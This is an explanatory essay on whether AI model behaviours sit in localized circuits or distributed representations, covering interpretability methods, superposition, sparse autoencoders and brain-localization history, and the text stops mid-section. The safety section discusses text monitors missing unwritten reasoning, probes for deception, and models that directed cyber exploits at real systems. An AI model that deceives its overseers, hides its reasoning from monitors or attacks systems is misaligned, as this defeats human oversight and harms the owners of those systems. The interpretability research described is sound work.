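# Are the behaviours of AI models found in localized circuits or in distributed representations?

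## What the search for circuits assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks by working out what their internal parts do. A neural network is a large mathematical function, and automated training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside it (its weights, or parameters). Even the engineers who train a network therefore do not know at first how it produces its outputs. Researchers usually look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts, together with the connections between them, that reproduces some behaviour of the whole network.

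The search for circuits assumes that a person can trace a behaviour to a small set of internal parts, name those parts, and test whether they do what the names imply. This could be true of some behaviours and not others. Finishing a phrase that appeared earlier in a document might depend on a few dedicated parts, while a general tendency to mislead users might depend slightly on nearly every part of the network. Neuroscientists have had much the same argument about the brain since the nineteenth century. For AI, the question matters in practice because many plans for detecting or removing dangerous behaviour assume that specific parts produce it.

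### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token that might come next.

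Circuit researchers commonly describe this process in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). They call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and these components change the stream only by adding to it. If x is the stream at some position when it enters a layer, the heads turn it into x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, where each h is the output of one head. The MLP block then turns it into x″ = x′ + m, where m is the block's output. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one component adds stays there for later components to use unless one of them cancels it.

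Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head's output is W_O W_V (A_i1 x₁ + A_i2 x₂ + …). The number A_ij determines how much the head takes from position j, and the two matrices determine what it takes and in what form it adds the result to the stream. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. The values these components compute on an input are the model's activations, which change with every input. The weights do not change after training.

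The residual stream is hard to divide into parts because it has no privileged axes. If one rotated the whole stream and applied the same rotation to every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate is therefore a poor candidate for a meaningful part, so researchers look instead for directions, which are fixed patterns of values across many coordinates or many neurons. The stream also carries signals from far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have fed into the stream for each of its dimensions. Their reverse engineering covered only models with one or two layers and no MLP blocks, and they reported much less success with MLP blocks than with attention heads.

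### Ablation, patching, steering and probing

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know how.

A researcher might begin with ablation, which removes the contribution of one part of the model. She replaces an attention head's output with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on some other text, then runs the prompt again. If the probability of the answer "Paris" drops from 90% to 20%, the head contributed to that answer.

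Patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", saves the activation of one component, and copies it into the run on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model now outputs "Rome", that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. For example, she could average the activations on French text, subtract the average on English text, and add the difference to the activations on an English prompt. If the model then continues the prompt in French, the direction influences the output language.

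Probing does not interfere with the model. The researcher collects activations on thousands of sentences about landmarks and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to tell from the activations alone whether the landmark is in Europe. A probe that succeeds on new sentences shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes pick up correlations, not causes.

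### Three strengths of the assumption

The statement that behaviours have circuits can mean at least three things, and they demand very different amounts of the network:

1. Each behaviour has one unique circuit.
2. Each behaviour has some small circuit that is sufficient to produce it, perhaps one of several.
3. Each behaviour has a compact description in some basis, though its physical parts lie spread across the network.

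A basis here is a choice of axes for describing activations. The axes can be individual neurons or directions that each involve many neurons.

If the unique circuit in (1) is small, then (1) implies (2). And (2) implies (3), because a list of a few parts and their connections is already a compact description. Neither implication holds in reverse. A model with two separate sets of heads, either of which can retrieve "Paris", satisfies (2) but not (1). If ten thousand neurons each push the stream slightly along a single "located in France" direction, a researcher can describe the mechanism in a sentence but can't list a few neurons responsible for it, so (3) holds without (2). The difference matters when someone tries to delete a behaviour. Deleting the circuit deletes the behaviour under (1), but under (2) another circuit may still produce it. If only (3) holds, there may be no manageable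 set of components to delete, though subtracting the direction might work.

"Small" also needs defining, because a mechanism can shrink as a fraction of the model while growing too large for a person to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss, a measure of prediction error, to 2.9 percent. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. These counts cover everything the model computes at a token, so the circuit for a single behaviour could be far smaller.

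Philosophers of science object to (1) on more basic grounds. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) replies that there is no single natural way to divide a complex system. A biologist may study an organism, an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these is the one correct level. The paper argues that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes will favour different decompositions. This seems right, but it leaves a narrower version of (1) intact. Once researchers have chosen attention heads as the level of description, there is an answer to whether one particular set of heads, and no other, can produce a behaviour.

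At least one known mechanism has a compact description that nobody would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. People would add and carry, but the network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. The case supports (3), but the right basis may be one that no human would try first.

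### The claims of "Zoom In"

The assumption in its current form goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed to spend thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and weights, and they did so on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They summarized their beliefs in three claims. First, features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "curve" or "floppy ear". Second, weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can rigorously study and understand. Third, analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they called universality.

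They called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

Their best evidence concerned curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and when the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the next began. When they optimised images to excite one of these neurons, the images showed curves. The weights also fit this interpretation, since a curve detector is excited by simpler detectors of similar orientation at each point along the curve and inhibited by those of opposite orientation. The researchers had much less evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors and a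 few other low-level features in several vision networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal. They added that circuits research could continue even if universality were false, though researchers might then have to study each important model from scratch.

Olah and colleagues also found that many neurons respond to several different things, which makes circuits harder to trace. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attributed this mixing to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. When two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

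A circuit in "Zoom In" explains how a network builds one feature out of earlier features, often with fewer than a dozen features involved. It does not explain a behaviour of the whole model. Olah and colleagues conceded that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about behaviour, but suggested that "with sufficient effort" researchers could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits. The search for circuits relies on this being possible, and curve detectors do little to support it. Yet when He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, they listed the three speculative claims from "Zoom In" as the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

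### Strategies from the life sciences

Researchers can also treat the assumption as a way of working rather than a belief about networks. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect the search for circuits with strategies that the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described in the life sciences. In decomposition, researchers break a phenomenon into simpler sub-functions. In localization, they assign each sub-function to a part of the system that might carry it out. In recomposition, they build the system back up from what they have learned to see whether it works.

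In the later, fuller study of the curve detectors, the researchers did all of this. They sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families according to what excited them, then followed connections backwards from the curve detectors towards the input. Edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into early curve detectors and then full curve detectors. The neurons might merely have learned a finite list of curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves with varying fill and colour. The neurons still responded. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.

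The circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, and a few English sentences describe its algorithm. This is good evidence for a compact description, as in (3), but it supports (2) only if 50,000 parameters count as small. It has little bearing on uniqueness, and Olah and colleagues had already mentioned many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Kästner and Crook also rely on the idea that many parts can have a simple description when they answer the worry that a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is too complex to explain. They argue that patterns recur and that a fairly abstract account is often enough.

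The search for circuits can be useful even if its assumptions are false. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network, describe what the parts do, and then validate the descriptions. If validation fails, they improve the decomposition or the hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues already regard single neurons and single attention heads, the obvious parts, as failures because both respond to several unrelated things. The cycle's weakness is that it has no rule for when to conclude that there is no small circuit to find, so a researcher who fails to find one can always blame the decomposition.

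Researchers disagree about whether the search for circuits will succeed. Cammarata expects it to, and his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others share this expectation in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Others are doubtful. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of top models' inner workings below 0.01%. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that systems this complex resist explanation part by part.

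### What safety researchers hope to gain

Safety researchers want four things from this work: to notice dangerous behaviour, to explain it, to remove it, and to rule it out.

Noticing what a model is computing has become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the model's text can therefore miss more of that reasoning, which a monitor that reads activations might detect.

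Kästner and Crook illustrate explanation with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and to anticipate in new images. Anthropic's team now investigates more serious incidents in a similar way, including cyber exploits that its models directed at real systems.

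Removal would mean editing the internal mechanism while leaving the rest of the model intact. Ruling out a mechanism is the most demanding, because showing that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its overseers requires accounting for the whole model, not just the parts that have been examined. Full decomposition would have served that purpose, and it was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar shift for Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

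All four hopes depend on how the network implements the behaviour in question. For deception, He and colleagues ask whether a model represents the true state of the world, and the intention to deceive or to answer truthfully, in particular parts of the network or throughout it.

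## What "localized" and "distributed" mean

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether deception is localized in it, because the word "localized" can answer four different questions:

1. Where do the parts that carry an item sit? They may lie together, in one patch of cortex or one layer of a model, or in many places. An item is whatever the system represents, such as a face, a word or an intention to mislead.
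2. How many units carry one item?
3. In which basis does the analyst count units, neurons or directions?
4. Does the system use the information, or can an outside observer merely read it off?

The answers can differ even within a single small region of the brain. The fusiform face area, in the human visual cortex, responds strongly to faces, so face processing looks spatially localized. If many neurons in the region jointly carry a face's identity, that identity is distributed across neurons, though a few coordinates along well-chosen axes might be enough to specify it. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle point out in *Representation with a capital 'R'* that experimenters can also decode houses and chairs from the activity of face-selective neurons. Unless the brain uses that activity to recognise houses and chairs, the information is present but unused. Whether chairs are "represented in the face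 area" then depends on whether "represented" means that the information is present or that the brain uses it.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) already separated the question of where a representation is from the question of how many units it uses. It described its representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Mental images and sentence structures would occupy different modules, but two mental images would be two patterns of activity over the same units in one module. This was a reply to readers who thought distributed representations conflicted with the evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs.

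### One-unit codes and population codes

The extreme case of a one-unit code is the "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that fires only when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) cites a real cell that resembles it, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human medial temporal lobe, which responded selectively to the actress. The rival view is that brains use population codes. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* (Nadeau, 2020) states without qualification that patterns of activity across large populations of neurons encode the brain's representations.

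Hinton and his colleagues gave the definitions that most later writers use. In a local representation, each entity has one computing element of its own. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. A representation must meet both conditions to be distributed. A thousand identical grandmother cells, for example, would represent one entity with many elements, but they would not form a distributed representation because each element would represent only that entity.

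Their main argument for distributed codes was efficiency. Suppose a network must register where a dot lies on a square. A local code divides the square into small tiles and gives each tile a unit, so 10,000 units distinguish only 100 positions along a side. In what Hinton and colleagues called coarse coding, each unit responds to a large circular zone that overlaps with others. The pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and larger zones give it more edges to cross. In a space of k dimensions, the number of positions that n units can distinguish along a line is proportional to n·r^(k−1), where r is the radius of the zones. Doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies the accuracy by 32, although each unit becomes less specific. The method fails when many dots appear close together, because each unit then responds to several of them and the pattern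 no longer shows where each dot is. Coarse coding therefore requires items to be sparse, with only a few present at once.

Distributed codes also generalize without any additional mechanism. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from its chimpanzee pattern, it will partly associate gorillas with liking onions too, because the gorilla pattern overlaps. The drawback is that each connection helps to store many patterns, so Hinton and colleagues concluded that nobody could point to the place that holds a particular memory. They also acknowledged that the contrast between local and distributed codes can be unclear. If a network has one unit per concept but activity spreads from each unit to its neighbours, activating the chimpanzee concept turns on many units, as it would in a distributed code. However, the local code still has a single unit through which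 the network can access the concept.

Smolensky's chapter in the same two-volume work (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) was about how to relate a neural description of such a network to a conceptual one. He argued that a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units and that a single unit stands for something finer than a concept. He restated this a year later in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987), and in his later *Symbolic functions from neural computation* he wrote that individual neurons have no conceptual meaning. If he is right about language models, a researcher who labels their neurons one at a time will never find one for deception, though a pattern for deception may well exist across many neurons.

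"Distributed" covers two different schemes, which *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. For four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a red square by turning on two of them. A dense code needs only four, since four on-off neurons have 16 joint states. The compositional and dense codes both spread a red square over several neurons, but only the compositional code lets a researcher understand the parts separately. In the dense code, a weighted sum of neurons cannot in general pick out "red". The dense code also cannot represent a red square and a blue circle at once, since its neurons can be in only one joint state. Olah dismisses as trivial a third sense of "distributed",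 which is a local code with its axes rotated.

### Superposition: three features in two neurons

Networks can mix these schemes by storing more features than they have neurons, provided that few features are active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks. Each network compresses a list of feature values x to a shorter list h = Wx, then estimates the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction along which the network stores one feature, b is a constant offset, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

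An example with two neurons and three features shows how this works. Let feature 1 lie along (1, 0), feature 2 along (−1/2, √3/2) and feature 3 along (−1/2, −√3/2), so they are 120 degrees apart, and let b be zero. The neurons can take negative values. To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the readout of feature i as its true value xᵢ plus cross-talk, which is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over the other features. Here every product wᵢ·wⱼ is −1/2. The last column of the table gives the readouts with the first neuron deleted, again with negative values set to zero.

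| Active features | Stored vector | Readouts of 1, 2, 3 | Negatives set to zero | First neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

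When one feature is active, all the cross-talk is negative and ReLU removes it, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two are active, the network still identifies the right pair but recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel to (0, 0), so the output is the same as for an empty input. Like coarse coding, the scheme works well only when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When features were dense, a network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

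The first neuron contributes to all three features, but an experimenter who deleted it in a lesion study and tested one feature at a time would call it "the feature 1 neuron". Deleting it abolishes feature 1 but only reduces the readouts of features 2 and 3 to 0.75, because it supplies a quarter of each. When features 2 and 3 are active together, the stored vector is (−1, 0), so the first neuron carries all of it.

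The lesion result also depends on the arbitrary orientation of the three directions. Rotating them all by 30 degrees leaves the intact network's behaviour unchanged, just as rotating a transformer's residual stream does. But deleting the first neuron now leaves feature 3 unaffected and makes features 1 and 2 indistinguishable, because their readouts are both 0.25 whichever of the two is active.

Real MLP neurons are less arbitrary, because their nonlinear functions would give different results after a rotation. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each neuron served a single feature if the features occurred often, but every neuron served several if the features were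 extremely rare. The number of neurons per feature thus depends partly on how often features occur in the data. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results extend to large networks.

Zhou and Klindt have since proved when one-unit codes should appear in networks trained to classify inputs. Suppose that each input has several independent underlying variables, that all of them matter to the label, and that the network has exactly as many neurons as there are variables. The best solution recovers the variables but generally mixes them, so that each neuron responds to several. If the variables are also sparse in a particular statistical sense, activations cannot be negative, and training favours low activity, then every neuron in the best solution is a grandmother cell, encoding exactly one variable. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that the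 numbers of neurons and variables match, so it does not show that large language models should have such cells. Cammarata's expectation that most of a language model's neurons have one main function is still an empirical conjecture, though the theorem makes it a little less surprising.

### Features as directions

Researchers who look for directions rather than neurons rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues split into two claims. Decomposability means that we can describe a network's activations in terms of features that make sense independently. Linearity means that each feature has a direction, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength: a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … Only the step from feature strengths to activations has to be linear, so the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input.

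The best-known evidence that features are stored as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also reason to expect this, because a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can detect any direction in the previous layer in one step, while a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to extract. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so there is room for many features.

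A feature that involves thousands of neurons can still count as localized, because it is a single coordinate in a basis that includes its direction. Suppose the direction has a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 neurons, which makes the feature about as distributed as it could be in the basis of neurons. When the feature becomes active at a strength of 5, each neuron changes by 0.05. If every neuron also fluctuates independently by about 0.5 for other reasons, the change is too small to notice in any single neuron. But adding up all 10,000 neurons with these weights gives a signal of 5 against noise of about 0.5. Deleting one neuron weakens the signal by only a hundredth of one percent, while subtracting the direction removes it completely.

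The example supplies the direction in advance. In a real model nobody knows the directions, or how many there are.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions without telling it what to look for. They collect activations from one place in a model over a large body of text. For each activation a, the autoencoder computes a code z and then a reconstruction â:

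z = ReLU(W_e(a − b_e) + c_e)

â = W_d z + b_d

The W's are matrices and the b's and c are constant offsets, all learned in training. The code has many more entries than the activation, often tens of thousands. Each column of W_d is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of z gives that feature's strength. In the form that Zhao sets out, training minimizes the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

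The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the code's entries, which penalizes codes with many active features. Designers usually also fix the length of the columns of W_d. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features, by shrinking the code's entries and lengthening the columns to compensate.

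The penalty picks out particular axes. Without it, one could rotate the code and undo the rotation in the decoder without changing the reconstruction, so no entry in the code would have a stable meaning. If only a few features are active on each input, most rotations make the code denser and raise the loss. In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder whose decoder columns are the three feature directions can turn the stored vector (1, 0) into the code (1, 0, 0), recovering a feature that has no dedicated neuron.

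Zhou and Klindt give general conditions under which this kind of recovery can work. The features must be sparse, with at most k active at once, and no two different combinations of k or fewer features may produce the same activation. The toy network meets this condition if only one feature is active at a time, but not if two can be, because features 1 and 2 together produce the same vector as feature 3 at a strength of −1. The network must also have at least as many neurons as there are independent dimensions that matter to its task. With fewer, the best encoding is generally nonlinear and no set of directions recovers the features. In their simulations with eight such dimensions, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones whenever the network had fewer than eight neurons, but not when it had eight. Nobody knows whether large language models have enough neurons to meet this condition.

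### Missing, split and unstable features

A sparse autoencoder never accounts for the whole activation. Some of the error comes from the penalty. If one feature is active at strength x along a direction of length 1, the autoencoder minimizes (x − z)² + λz, which gives z = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and one weaker than 0.1 comes out as 0. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries, but the error a − â still contains whatever the discarded entries would have explained. The original model can still use that remainder, so an explanation based only on features will miss the cause of any behaviour that depends on it.

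The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn the wrong features. Suppose that features 1 and 2 in the toy network often occur together. Representing them separately adds a penalty of 2λ, since each has strength 1. But their sum (0.5, 0.87) also has length 1, so an autoencoder with a spare column can point it in that direction and represent the pair as one feature, with a penalty of only λ. The autoencoder then has a "1 and 2" feature that the network does not have. A large autoencoder may split a general feature in much the same way, replacing "red" with features such as "red square" and "red circle". Zhao notes that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can separate them reliably.

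Some features may not correspond to a single direction. A network can represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle, so that adding three days means rotating by three sevenths of a turn. Neither of a point's two coordinates means much without the other. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) treats such circular representations as features in their own right, and describes two algorithms, known as "clock" and "pizza", that small models trained only on modular arithmetic use to compute with them. A sparse autoencoder might give each day its own direction, which would identify the days correctly but hide the circular order that the arithmetic depends on.

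The most damaging evidence is that retraining an autoencoder produces different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of what the model uses.

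Later work qualifies this conclusion. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. In a synthetic model whose true features were known, different runs could recover the same small subspace, such as a plane, but choose different axes within it. This might happen because a plane can have a definite meaning even if no pair of axes in it is special, as with the circle of days. These results are more reassuring for someone studying common features than for someone looking for a rare dangerous behaviour, because the feature for that behaviour might be among the unstable ones.

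*PhysSAE* (2026) draws a similar contrast in networks that solve physics equations. Different autoencoders trained on one network found features whose directions matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35, where 1 means identical. But a measure of how localized the causal effects were stayed stable, and *PhysSAE* concludes that localization is a property of the network and not of any one decomposition. That conclusion is slightly premature, because the measure was stable across separately trained networks, not across autoencoders trained on the same network. A more direct test would train several autoencoders on one network and check whether each localizes the same effect to the same extent.

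### When "localized in some basis" is an empty claim

Researchers who can choose any basis can make any activation look localized, because an activation used as the first axis has exactly one nonzero coordinate. They can do something similar with sets of examples. In a space of n dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate any n + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled. A model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream therefore has a perfect "deception direction" for almost any 4,000 transcripts, even if the labels are random. The direction is evidence about the model only if it also works on transcripts that weren't used to find it.

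A probe can succeed on new examples by using a direction that isn't one of the model's own units. Olah's local code for coloured shapes has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, and no neuron for red. A probe can still detect red perfectly, even on new examples, by adding up the neurons for red squares, red circles and other red shapes. Whether red is a feature of that network depends on whether a later part of the network also adds up those neurons.

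Prince and colleagues predicted the responses of one person's fusiform face area from a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, using two kinds of regression. One could spread its weights freely over the layer's units, while the other had to use few units and only positive weights. Both predicted responses to new images about equally well. The researchers then deleted the 1% of units that each regression weighted most heavily and measured which of 1,000 image categories AlexNet could no longer recognise. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149, so which units seemed to matter depended heavily on the choice of regression. Similarly, recordings that find a signal all over a brain show where the signal is present, but not which regions rely on it.

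Intervening on a direction is therefore necessary, but it can produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. For example, adding enough of any direction that raises the score of the word "Paris" at the model's last layer will make the model output "Paris". This shows little about how the model normally retrieves the capital of France. Zhao makes the general point that steering may bypass the earlier computation that would ordinarily have produced the feature. A better test also removes the direction when it arises naturally, and checks that the behaviour fails on new inputs while other behaviours remain intact.

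Even a direction that passes locates only a feature, and the components that compute it may be elsewhere. A model might represent "this answer will mislead the user" as a single direction at layer 30, while thousands of neurons in earlier layers compute whether it is true. An engineer could then monitor the behaviour at one point without having found a small circuit for it.

A claim that deception is localized in some basis is informative if it could turn out false. For example, a researcher might use one set of prompts to choose a layer and a direction, then predict that activity along that direction will separate lies from honest mistakes on different prompts. The researcher might also predict that subtracting the direction will stop the lies without making the model worse at anything else. If the direction works only on the original prompts, or if subtracting it makes the model's answers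 worse in general, the claim is wrong, even if someone then proposes another basis.

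## The dispute over localization in the brain

Neuroscientists have tested claims about localization on living brains since the 1820s, by cutting, stimulating and recording. Their results often seemed to contradict each other because they studied different functions, in different animals, at different levels of detail.

### Gall, Flourens and Broca

Around 1800 the Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall claimed that the surface of the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for one mental faculty. He eventually listed 27 faculties, including pride, love of offspring and a talent for numbers. Gall assumed that a powerful organ would be large and would push the skull outwards, so he looked for bumps on the heads of people with unusual talents or vices. His followers could explain away exceptions. If a gentle man had a large organ of destructiveness, for example, they could say that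 another organ restrained it.

The French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested Gall's claim in the 1820s by removing parts of the brains of pigeons, rabbits and other animals. Damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, disturbed an animal's coordination, and damage to the medulla, near the spinal cord, stopped its breathing. Flourens therefore accepted that these large divisions have different functions. But as he sliced away more of the cerebral hemispheres, the animals seemed to lose perception, judgement and will together, wherever he began cutting. He concluded that the hemispheres work as a single unit. However, he could observe little more than whether the animals moved, ate and reacted, so his tests could not have revealed the loss of an ability like speech.

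Speech provided the first widely accepted case of localization within the hemispheres. In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca examined a dying patient named Leborgne, who for many years had said almost nothing but "tan", though he seemed to understand much of what people said. The autopsy revealed damage to the left frontal lobe. A few months later Broca found damage in nearly the same place in a second patient, Lelong, who had been able to say only a few words. Researchers scanned both preserved brains in 2007 and found that the damage ran deep into the fibres beneath the surface. These cases therefore don't establish that damage to the patch of cortex now known as Broca's area was what caused the loss of speech.

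Carl Wernicke, a German neurologist, soon proposed a more detailed account. According to *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* (Frisch, 2014), Wernicke thought that Broca's area stored the movements needed to say words, that an area in the left temporal lobe stored their sounds, and that fibres connected the two. His model divided language into simpler functions and localized each of those, rather than language as a whole. This is still the usual strategy.

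### Motor cortex and the meeting in London

In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied weak electric currents to the exposed cortex (the outer layer of the hemispheres) of dogs. At some sites towards the front, the current made muscles on the opposite side of the body twitch, and different sites moved the neck, foreleg, hind leg and face. Fritsch and Hitzig then removed the foreleg site in two dogs. The dogs placed the paw badly but could still walk, so their control of the leg evidently depended only partly on that site.

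Two physiologists argued over such results at the International Medical Congress in London in 1881. Friedrich Goltz presented a dog that could walk, run and react to its surroundings, although he said he had removed most of the cortex that supposedly controlled these abilities. David Ferrier presented a monkey whose right arm and leg had been paralysed since he removed the motor area of its left hemisphere, and another that had seemed deaf since he removed part of both temporal lobes. A committee later examined the brains of the dog and the paralysed monkey. The monkey's lesion was where Ferrier had said, but the dog's was smaller than Goltz had claimed.

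Most of the audience sided with Ferrier, but Goltz's observation wasn't simply a mistake. Dogs depend less on motor cortex for walking than monkeys do for using their hands, so a correct claim about the motor cortex of one species could be wrong about another.

The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson accepted much of the evidence for localization but objected to inferring that a function is located wherever damage disrupts it. Nazarova and Blagovechtchenski (2015), in *Modern Brain Mapping*, give his warning as "localization of a symptom is not localization of a function". In Wernicke's model, for example, cutting the fibres between the two language areas would stop a patient from repeating words, although the fibres store neither sounds nor movements. A lesion can also cause symptoms by disturbing distant regions, and researchers now try to trace these effects with lesion network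 mapping.

Symptoms also change with the situation. Jackson noticed that patients who had lost most of their speech could often still swear or exclaim. Kurt Goldstein, a student of Wernicke's who treated brain-injured soldiers during and after the First World War, saw patients use a word in conversation that they could not produce when he asked them to name a picture. According to Frisch, Goldstein found that focal damage almost never abolished one ability and left all the others untouched. If a patient can say "cup" at breakfast but not in the clinic, the lesion has not destroyed a store that contains the word. It may have damaged something more general, such as the ability to use a word outside its usual setting.

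### Lashley's rats

The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent more than 30 years looking for the place where the brain stores a habit. He first worked with Shepherd Franz, who taught him to remove parts of the cortex, and W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts that they had already found little evidence for localization by 1917. In his 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, Lashley summarized his results in two principles:

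- **Equipotentiality** means that any intact part of a functional area can carry out the functions of the whole area, though perhaps less efficiently.
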